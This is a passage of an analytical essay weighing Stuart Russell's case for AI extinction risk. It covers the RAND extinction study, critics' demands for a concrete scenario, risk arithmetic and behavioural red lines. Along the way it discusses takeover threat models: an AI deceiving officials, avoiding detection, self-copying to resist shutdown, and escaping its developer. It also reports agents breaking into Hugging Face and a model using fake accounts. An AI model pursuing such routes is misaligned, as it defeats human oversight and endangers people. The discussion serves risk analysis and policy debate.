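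A sceptic about the heat scenario can reply that the Sun always conserved energy. Kelvin had missed a source of energy, and when physicists found it, they kept the law and extended it to include that source. They did the same with beta decay, a kind of radioactivity in which some energy seemed to vanish. Niels Bohr was willing to consider that energy might not be conserved in beta decay. Wolfgang Pauli suggested in 1930 that an unseen particle was carrying the missing energy away, and experimenters detected the particle in 1956.

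New science can overturn a conservation law. Until 1957 physicists believed that parity was conserved, which means roughly that nature treats every process and its mirror image alike. Then Chien-Shiung Wu and her colleagues showed that radioactive cobalt breaks the rule. But the conservation of energy has passed every test in laboratories and engines for more than 150 years.

An unknown source of energy would help Russell's machine only with its power supply. Under known physics, fusing about 40,000 tonnes of hydrogen would already release enough energy to run a perfectly efficient refrigerator for the whole atmosphere. The machine would still have to build equipment that could draw heat out of all the air on Earth in 20 minutes and put it somewhere else.

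Physicists have considered whether intelligence alone could take the place of the refrigerator. In 1867 James Clerk Maxwell imagined a tiny being that watched the molecules in a gas and opened a door only for the fast ones. One side of the box would get hotter and the other colder, apparently without any work. Szilard analysed such beings in a 1929 paper, four years before his walk in London, and argued that they would have to use energy to get the information they needed. Later physicists argued that the energy is needed to erase the being's records. However clever the being is, it can't cool the gas using less energy than a perfect refrigerator would.

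A machine could escape these limits only by finding physics that overrides the known laws for ordinary air at ordinary temperatures, which seems very unlikely. The physicist Sean Carroll argues that any unknown particle or force strong enough to affect everyday matter would already have shown up in experiments. Dark matter and the physics of black holes are still poorly understood, but neither noticeably affects the weather. Carroll's argument assumes that the basic framework of modern physics is right, so it can't rule out the possibility completely. But anyone who defends the heat scenario by appealing to unknown laws could defend any other disaster the same way, and no evidence could count for or against such a claim.

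Russell's main argument doesn't need unknown physics, and he is usually more careful about physics than in the atmosphere scenarios. *Human Compatible* says that superintelligent AI would help people live forever and travel faster than light "if those were indeed possible". In *If We Succeed*, Russell calls both ideas staples of science fiction and bases his estimate of AI's economic value on technology that people already have. His case that superhuman machines are possible also rests on ordinary physics. In a 2014 article, he and the physicists Max Tegmark, Frank Wilczek and Stephen Hawking argued that no physical law stops particles from forming something that computes better than a brain.

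Known physics also allows slower ways to wreck the climate. RAND has looked at whether an AI could overheat the planet with greenhouse gases. An AI could also cool the planet by blocking some of the sunlight. When Mount Pinatubo erupted in 1991, it put millions of tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the upper atmosphere and cooled the Earth by about half a degree for a year or two. An AI with enough aircraft could do the same on a larger scale, and if it kept going it could ruin harvests around the world. But it would have to fly those aircraft for months or years, so people would have time to notice them and try to bring them down.

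## Whether the argument needs a detailed extinction scenario

The heat and oxygen scenarios fail when the quantities are calculated, and Russell hasn't offered a detailed replacement. Many critics think this is a problem for his whole argument, because nobody can assess the danger if nobody can describe how superhuman AI would kill everyone. Russell and others who share his worry reply that they can't describe how because the AI would be so much more capable than humans, just as Deep Blue's programmers couldn't foresee its moves.

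### A risk without a named hazard

Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, bases the complaint on a common formula:

risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability

If a house beside a river is worth $300,000 (the exposure), the chance of a flood is 1 percent a year (the hazard), and a flood would destroy 40 percent of the house's value (the vulnerability), the owner's expected loss is 0.01 × 300,000 × 0.4 = $1,200 a year. With AI, everyone is exposed. But Benthall objects that the term "AI" is too imprecise to specify the hazard. Without a definite hazard, it is also hard to say how vulnerable people are.

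People calculate some risks without knowing how the harm will come about. A car insurer can use records of millions of drivers to estimate how many will crash, without predicting which driver will skid on which bend. Elo ratings similarly use past results to predict the winner of a chess game. No such record exists for superhuman AI, so anyone who compares it to a chess opponent has to give reasons instead of statistics. Russell's reasons are that the machine's objective would differ from what people want, that it would resist correction, and that its ability would bring it power.

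### When "it would find a way" is a good answer

Even a perfect chess player can't win with only a king. Greater skill decides a game only if winning is still possible from the current position, and an onlooker who bets on the stronger player assumes that it is. Similarly, defenders of Russell's argument don't have to predict what a superhuman AI would do, but they do need some reason to think that its circumstances would allow it to escape human control.

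A scenario can supply that reason. One plausible route that breaks no physical law is enough to show that the machine could win, even if it would choose another. Yudkowsky and Soares use a scenario this way in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, part of which is a story about a fictional AI called Sable that escapes from its developer and eventually wipes out humanity. They offer the story as an illustration and expect its details to be wrong, but they are confident about the ending. Similarly, someone who drops an ice cube into hot water knows that it will melt but not where each molecule will go.

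Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, accusing it and OpenAI, where he had worked before, of "gambling with our lives" (Franzen, *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, 2026). When people then asked him how AI would end humanity, he wrote that it was "very difficult to convey specific scenarios" and that he needed to work on it (ABC News, *A look at AI doomsday scenarios*, 2026). His wording doesn't make clear whether he had a scenario that was hard to explain or no specific one at all. His answer would support the critics only if he had no specific scenario and other people couldn't supply one either.

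The reply stops being sound when its defenders count every workable scenario in their favour and treat every broken one as irrelevant. This violates the rules of probability, because if finding a workable scenario should make someone more confident that AI could kill everyone, then searching and finding none should make them less confident. How much less depends on how likely the search was to find one if it existed.

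Suppose somebody starts out thinking it equally likely that a route exists or doesn't. A team searches and finds nothing:

| Team's chance of finding a route if one exists | Probability of a route after the failed search |
|---|---|
| 90% | 9% |
| 30% | 41% |
| 5% | 49% |

The last row is closest to Russell's position. If a superhuman machine could think of far more than any human team, then people's failure to find an extinction scenario is weak evidence about what the machine could do. But anyone who takes this view also gives up most of the evidence that scenarios could provide, and needs other evidence for the argument.

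Researchers can check some predictions of Russell's argument without a scenario, by observing whether models resist correction, collect access they don't need or hide what they are doing. If models became far more capable and still let people correct them, even when nothing suggested a test, that would be strong evidence against the third of Russell's five steps. His reply about unforeseeable plans is reasonable as long as he applies it only to the machine's methods. If he also used it to dismiss good behaviour, by saying that a clever enough machine would behave well until it was ready, no observation of behaviour could count against him. Developers would then need to examine the machine's goals, and they have only partial methods for doing this with today's models.

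### The RAND study

A RAND team led by Michael Vermeer looked for a way AI could cause human extinction, and published its work in May 2025 as *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Vermeer (2025) describes the work for general readers in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team consisted of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician, and Vermeer was sceptical at the start. Their hypothesis, which a single good counterexample would refute, was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, too numerous and too widely spread.

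The team considered only scenarios in which every human being dies, not a global catastrophe or the collapse of society. They asked whether an AI could kill everyone, leaving aside whether it would try. They then took three dangers that people often call existential and worked out how an AI might exploit each.

#### Nuclear war

The team considered three ways AI could lead to the use of nuclear weapons. A government might deliberately make AI part of its chain of decisions. An AI might deceive the people in charge by sending false messages about an enemy's intentions or by manipulating technical data. Or it might take control of the weapons without permission.

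Even an AI that could launch all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads would probably leave survivors. People live in too many places for the explosions to reach them all, and there aren't enough warheads to contaminate all the farmland. The fires would put less ash into the air than the impact that probably killed the dinosaurs, even if the AI aimed at the places with the most to burn. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the RAND report as finding "no plausible way" for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons.

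#### A pandemic

A disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer says that a few thousand could be enough for the species to recover. The disease would have to kill about 99.99995 percent to leave only 4,000 of 8.2 billion people. People would also isolate themselves once they understood what was happening, so an AI would then need some way to reach isolated communities.

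In the article, Vermeer calls a pandemic a plausible extinction threat. The team was more cautious in the report, writing that they couldn't determine whether this was a likely extinction risk and "cannot rule out the possibility". They were doubtful partly because the power stations and networks an AI depends on would almost certainly stop working as the people who run them died.

#### Greenhouse gases

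Ordinary climate change wouldn't kill everyone, even if an AI made it worse, because some people could move to places that remained habitable, near the poles if necessary. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. The team calculated that a quantity of these gases smaller than the mass of plastic the world makes each year could leave nowhere for people to live.

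This case came closest to refuting the hypothesis. The team called it "a true extinction threat" but said it was unclear how AI would be instrumental in it. An AI would have to hide the factories from international monitoring for as long as people could still shut them down, which would be hard with factories on that scale.

#### What an AI would need

Vermeer and his colleagues concluded that an AI would fail unless it had all of these:

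- the objective of causing human extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as chemical plants
- the ability to persuade or deceive people and to avoid detection
- the ability to keep running without human maintainers

Vermeer thinks it plausible that developers could create an AI with all four, on purpose or by mistake. But he says none of the scenarios could happen by accident, meaning that an AI with some other objective wouldn't cause extinction as a side effect.

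That conflicts with Russell's account, in which the danger comes from machines that pursue some other goal. Killing people is not a goal of the chemist's machine in the ocean scenario, and nobody set out to drive gorillas from their forests. For greenhouse gases, the team's reason is that causing extinction would require hiding such large-scale work from human observers. This assumes that people could still stop the work if they saw it. A machine that nobody could stop would have no need to hide, and it might change the atmosphere because doing so helped its factories run. The RAND conclusion is therefore much stronger if people are still in control than if they have already lost it.

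### What a study of known means can settle

The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that tries to raise awareness of such risks, replied to RAND in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025). It objected that the RAND team had given no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to three methods that humans already know about. It argued that the team had, in effect, tried to predict what something much smarter than them would do.

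This is a fair limit on the study, though it applies more to the nuclear case than to the whole. A calculation about warheads can show that warheads wouldn't be enough, but not that every other method would fail. Vermeer and his colleagues were trying to describe one route to extinction rather than list them all, and they partly succeeded in the greenhouse case. They also looked at the methods one at a time, while acknowledging that a capable enemy might combine several and that people who survived one disaster would be more vulnerable to the next. A study of known means therefore supports Russell's argument fairly well if it finds a route, but is only weak evidence against it if it finds none.

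Some of the RAND results also apply to unknown methods, because they concern people rather than weapons. Any method would have to reach people on remote islands, in submarines and at polar research stations. Any method that stopped people from working would also threaten the machine's electricity supply until robots could replace those workers. Someone who appeals to an unknown method still has to explain how it would deal with these problems.

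The Observatory's other objection is that conquerors seldom kill everyone. The German bombing of Rotterdam in May 1940 killed about 1,150 people, roughly 0.01 percent of the Dutch population, and the country surrendered. An AI that gained control in a similar way could cause extinction later, by any means and over any length of time. Humans could therefore lose control under conditions that fall far short of the standard RAND set.

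The example has a weakness, because the Dutch surrendered to an army that was already in their country and threatening to bomb the next city. An AI would need something comparable, and a commenter on the article asked for a concrete strategy that an AI could use. The Observatory admitted that its account was speculative and that calculations could do little to prove or disprove it.

The last of the five steps in Russell's argument is that humanity could lose control *or* die out. He would consider losing control a disaster even if everyone lived, because people would have no say over their future and no way to get it back. Showing that it is very hard to kill the last few thousand people therefore answers only the extinction half of that step.

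### The charge of science fiction

Other critics don't examine scenarios at all. Guerrero-Saade, the security researcher who calls the arguments science fiction, told ABC News that they appeal to "a certain childish style of thinking". Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning and, like Russell, a long-standing Berkeley professor, made a similar complaint in an October interview with Cerf (2026), *Michael I. Jordan on AI*. He says the word "superintelligence" belongs to science fiction and does great harm when it dominates public debate, though he doesn't call the idea absurd. He describes the people who resign over superintelligence as young and naive, with no experience of building products for real customers.

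In *AI as Social Technology* (2026), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi trace today's debates to the 1990s, when Vinge wrote essays and novels about a "Singularity" after which machines might casually eliminate humanity. They call it a scandal that the idea still shapes discussion. But Turing warned in 1951 that machines might take control, and Wiener worried in 1960 about machines that people couldn't interrupt, so the worry is older than Vinge's novels. An idea's origin also doesn't show whether it is true, since submarines and trips to the Moon appeared in fiction first too.

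Jordan objects more specifically to Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network researcher who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics. According to Jordan, Hinton believes that scientists have worked out how the brain learns, that they can reproduce this in silicon, and that many copies could pool what they learned until their abilities grew explosively. Jordan finds none of these steps credible. This is the right kind of criticism, since Hinton or anyone else can defend each step. It doesn't weaken Russell's argument much, because he doubts that neural networks alone lead to AGI and his argument starts from whatever machine eventually achieves it.

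Jordan blames the Hugging Face break-in on "bad engineering practices". He points out that chemical engineers would never let explosions happen just to see how bad they could get. Russell makes almost the same point when he compares AI with aircraft. Both think that engineers in an older field would not have worked that way, though Jordan sees the incident as a sign of sloppy experiments and Russell sees it as a sign of a bad design.

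### Whether the argument skips the obstacles

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) accept much more than Jordan does. They expect AI to transform society, think its abilities will keep improving quickly, and take seriously the prospect of AI that automates AI research. They chart opinions about AI along two axes, which show how seriously people take AI's potential and how seriously they take the obstacles between a new ability and its effects in the world.

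Kapoor and colleagues use the term "technological determinism" for the view that takes only AI's potential seriously. On this view, superintelligence will overcome every obstacle, so there is no point in studying the obstacles. They attribute this view to many AI executives and some of the industry's strongest critics. People who want to protect existing institutions from AI take the opposite view and treat the obstacles as permanent. Kapoor and colleagues say they take both the potential and the obstacles seriously, and they think too few others do.

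Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. A determinist says that superintelligence will soon cure nearly all diseases. A sceptic answers that clinical trials take years whatever the machine discovers. Kapoor and colleagues think the sceptic is right about trials but should go on to find out whether they could be faster.

The same method applies to extinction. "It would find a way" assumes that an AI could overcome every obstacle, while "it would need robots" assumes that a lack of robots would continue to stop it. RAND's list of four abilities is more useful than either claim because people can track each ability. For example, they can ask how many robots could maintain a power station this year, or how much the makers of dangerous chemicals would notice.

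Russell thinks that rules and better design could keep machines under control, and he fears that institutions could hand over power gradually, so he is not entirely a determinist. But his shortest statements, such as the gorilla comparison, leave out the obstacles. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor object to visions of the future that treat AI as "akin to a separate species", which the gorilla comparison does more or less explicitly.

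Kapoor and colleagues also want to make society more resilient, which they call the most neglected defence against AI risks. Resilience is useful when nobody can say what the threat will be, because spare transformers, disease surveillance and hospitals that can work without the internet would help against many different disasters. Vermeer similarly recommends fewer nuclear weapons, limits on the worst greenhouse gases and better monitoring for pandemics, as well as research on AI safety. Resilience wouldn't help much against an opponent that studied the defences and planned around them, which is the case Russell worries about most.

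### Who has to prove what

Russell avoids the demand for a scenario by saying that the developers of a dangerous technology must show that it is safe, and that nobody else has to show how it will go wrong. A drug company, for example, can't put a new drug on sale just because doctors can't explain how it would kill a patient.

Someone who predicts that superhuman AI would cause extinction has to support that prediction, while someone who asks for permission to build it has to show that the risk is low enough. Critics who ask Russell for a scenario are usually thinking of the first burden of proof, and Russell is usually talking about the second. If there is no evidence either way, neither burden has been met, so permission to build it has not been justified.

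The permission rule can apply only where there is already some reason to suspect danger. A toaster company doesn't have to prove that its toasters won't end civilisation, because there is no reason to suspect that they might. For AI, Russell can point to the arguments about fixed objectives, to what OpenAI's agents did in July, and to a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, which several AI company leaders signed, including Altman and Amodei.

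The rule also doesn't remove the need for scenarios. Aviation regulators require manufacturers to show that a failure that would destroy an airliner should happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. No company can fly for that long first, so its engineers list the ways the aircraft could fail and calculate the probability of each from the reliability of the parts. The developer still has to imagine the disasters, and may miss one. Boeing assumed that pilots would quickly counter a fault in one of the 737 MAX's control systems, but two crews failed to, in 2018 and 2019, and 346 people died.

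Vermeer rejects a strict version of the rule. He says that shutting AI down would make sense only if people cared little about its benefits, and that it is wrong to give these up to avoid "a potential but highly uncertain catastrophe". Russell would answer that many of the benefits don't need AGI. He cites the programs that predict the shapes of proteins, whose developers won a share of a Nobel Prize in 2024. In October 2025 he signed a letter that Whitworth describes as calling for a ban. Russell later said that the letter asked developers to wait until scientists were convinced that AGI could be safe and the public broadly accepted it, and that it wasn't meant as a ban. For a company that can't meet those conditions, such a request differs little from a ban.

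### The arithmetic of tolerable risk

Russell bases his limit on the chance of extinction, one in 100 million to one in a billion, on the one in ten million chance of a nuclear meltdown that he thinks people accept. In his testimony in the Musk case, quoted by PC Gamer, he gave the limit as one in 100 million and specified that it was per year. An asteroid as large as the one that ended the age of the dinosaurs hits the Earth about that often.

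The limit isn't especially strict when measured in expected deaths. For a population of 8.2 billion, a risk of one in 100 million per year means an average of 82 deaths a year. The Chernobyl accident may eventually kill about 4,000 people, according to a 2005 estimate by United Nations agencies. A one in ten million chance per year of such an accident amounts to 0.0004 expected deaths a year. By that measure, Russell allows AI about 200,000 times as much expected harm as a reactor.

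Russell's starting figure, however, is 1,000 times stricter than the target US regulators use, which is less than one case of core damage per reactor every 10,000 years. If he had started from their target, the same reasoning would have given a limit between one in 100,000 and one in a million.

Whitworth sets three executives' estimates beside Russell's claim that AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous": 25 percent from Amodei, 20 percent from Elon Musk and 10 percent from Pichai. Dividing the lowest and highest of these by Russell's limits gives much larger ratios:

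0.10 / 0.00000001 = 10 million

0.25 / 0.000000001 = 250 million

So the figures on the page imply a ratio between 10 million and 250 million, not between 100,000 and a million. But this division compares a total risk with a yearly limit, which is fair only if the whole risk falls in a single year. The result depends heavily on how many years one spreads it over:

| Estimate | Spread over | Ratio to 1 in 100 million a year | Ratio to 1 in a billion a year |
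|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | one year | 10 million | 100 million |
| 25% | one year | 25 million | 250 million |
| 10% | ten years | 1 million | 10 million |
| 25% | ten years | 2.5 million | 25 million |
| 10% | a century | 100,000 | 1 million |
| 25% | a century | 250,000 | 2.5 million |

Only the fifth row matches Russell's range. Franzen reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said in September 2026 that he thought the chance of extinction within the next decade was more than 10 percent. That estimate corresponds to the third row or worse.

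The comparison is also flawed because it treats catastrophe and extinction as the same outcome. Whitworth describes the executives' figures as the probability of "catastrophic harm to humanity", which could include disasters that most people survive, but Russell's limit is for extinction. If extinction made up only a tenth of the probability of catastrophic harm, every ratio in the table would be ten times too high.

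Even with the looser limits based on US reactor rules, and with the 10 percent risk spread over a century, AI would still be 100 to 1,000 times too dangerous. The companies could meet a standard of this kind only if the risk estimates were far too high.

### What the estimates are worth

The estimates of the probability of doom could easily be far too high or too low. The highest that Axios lists is 99.99 percent, from Yampolskiy, who also wrote the unpredictability proof. LeCun says only that doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Hinton has given a range of 10 to 20 percent, but told CNN that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess".

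Some of the spread comes from different uses of the word "doom", which can mean extinction, the collapse of civilisation or a permanent loss of control. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, quotes Christiano's 2023 estimates for the ten years after somebody builds AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. He put the chance that most humans die at 20 percent, but the chance that humanity irreversibly spoils its future in some way at 46 percent.

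Verbal estimates of extinction risk are no clearer than numerical ones. Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* (2026) reports on a Lancet study that treats both dangers as extinction threats this century but calls their likelihood low. If "low" meant 1 percent over a century, the risk would still be 10,000 times Russell's looser limit.

Narayanan and Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay that governments shouldn't base policy on estimates of the probability of extinction by AI, because there is no trustworthy way to arrive at them. Insurers estimate probabilities from past cases, but there are no past cases of extinction by AI, and nothing else seems similar enough to stand in for them. Astronomers can calculate the probability of an asteroid impact from the laws of motion and a count of the asteroids, but nobody has a comparable theory for AI. The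 estimates therefore rest on personal judgement, and expressing that judgement as a number makes it look more precise than it is.

A forecaster's record on other subjects doesn't help much either, because it mostly covers fairly common events. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1 percent chance to each of 100 unrelated disasters, and none of them happens. The chance of this result was about 37 percent (0.99^100) if 1 percent was right, and about 99 percent if the true figure was one in 10,000. The result is consistent with both, so a forecaster could exaggerate rare dangers a hundredfold for years before anyone could tell. The problem extends beyond AI, and *Extinction of the human species*, an academic review of possible causes, notes deep uncertainty and methodological difficulties in the whole subject.

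Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should prefer measures that make sense across a wide range of estimates of the risk. That is sensible, but a government that lets companies continue has also made a judgement about the risk, whether or not it writes down a number. If an estimate of 10 percent should be set aside because it is a guess, an estimate of one in a billion should be too.

The mathematician Timothy Gowers shows how people can act on a risk they can't measure. In Gowers (2026), *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, he explains that he joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety because he didn't know how worried to be. He writes that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. The arithmetic is correct, since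 0.001 × 8.2 billion is 8.2 million, but the 0.1 is invented. If the reduction were one ten-thousandth as large, the expected number would be about 820. Gowers uses the calculation as a reason to look into the subject, and it is a good one, but it's a poor way to decide how much to spend.

Russell's argument doesn't require the experts' risk estimates to be accurate. He testified that people would accept a risk of around one in 100 million per year, and that the experts have given no reason to think the real risk is close to that. That holds even if they are all guessing. The "100,000 to a million times" figure is therefore unnecessary to his argument, which is that no developer has shown the risk to be below the acceptable limit.

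Developers could not show by experience alone that a yearly risk is below one in 100 million, because 95 percent confidence would take about 300 million years without a failure. They would have to rely on analysis or proof, which Russell has long wanted and which nobody yet knows how to provide for a large language model.

### Behavioural red lines

For now, Russell makes the more modest proposal that laws should name some clearly unacceptable things an AI system must never do, which he calls behavioural red lines. He proposes this because "safe" is much harder to define for AI than for aircraft, as he said in January 2026. An aircraft is safe, roughly speaking, if it touches the ground only when somebody wants it to, but people can use a general AI system in countless ways, and it can do harm in as many. His examples of red lines are copying itself without human permission, posing as a human,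 and advising terrorists on biological weapons. In March 2024, he and other scientists from China and the West issued a statement in Beijing that proposed similar red lines, including one against cyberattacks.

Lawmakers can write these rules without an extinction scenario or a probability of doom. The rules are also relevant to some current events. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which a rule against cyberattacks would prohibit, and Claude Mythos 5, with its fake accounts, at least came close to posing as a human. In both cases, a regulator could have acted on what the system did without determining its goals.

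The effect of the lines depends on when developers have to show that a system stays within them. If a regulator acts only after a violation, the rule works like an ordinary criminal law. If developers have to show compliance before release, as Russell wants, they will need to understand their models much better than they do now. Some lines would be easier to verify than others. A small program could check whether a copy of the model's own files was leaving the data centre, but it wouldn't detect the model writing instructions for training a similar model elsewhere. No program can reliably check whether a paragraph of chemistry would help a terrorist, since that depends on who reads it and what they already know.

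The main objection to red lines is that rules for known harms don't cover unforeseen ones. This means red lines can't meet Russell's own standard. In the same month, he said that a rule is effective only if obeying it necessarily reduces the risk to an acceptable level, and that for extinction this level was presumably zero. His loophole principle also implies that a sufficiently intelligent machine would find ways around red lines.

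Red lines help guard against some harms that people haven't listed, because many different plans share the same steps. A machine trying to make itself hard to switch off would probably try to copy itself elsewhere, whatever it meant to do afterwards. A rule against copying would hinder it even if nobody had guessed the rest of the plan.

But some plans involve none of these steps. In *Human Compatible*, a machine that has to reduce energy use persuades people to have fewer children. It could do so openly as an AI, from a single data centre, without breaking into anything or helping any terrorist. Lawmakers could add a rule against this plan now that Russell has described it. For plans that nobody has described, he relies on machines that stay unsure what people want and ask before they act, but no company has built a frontier model that way.
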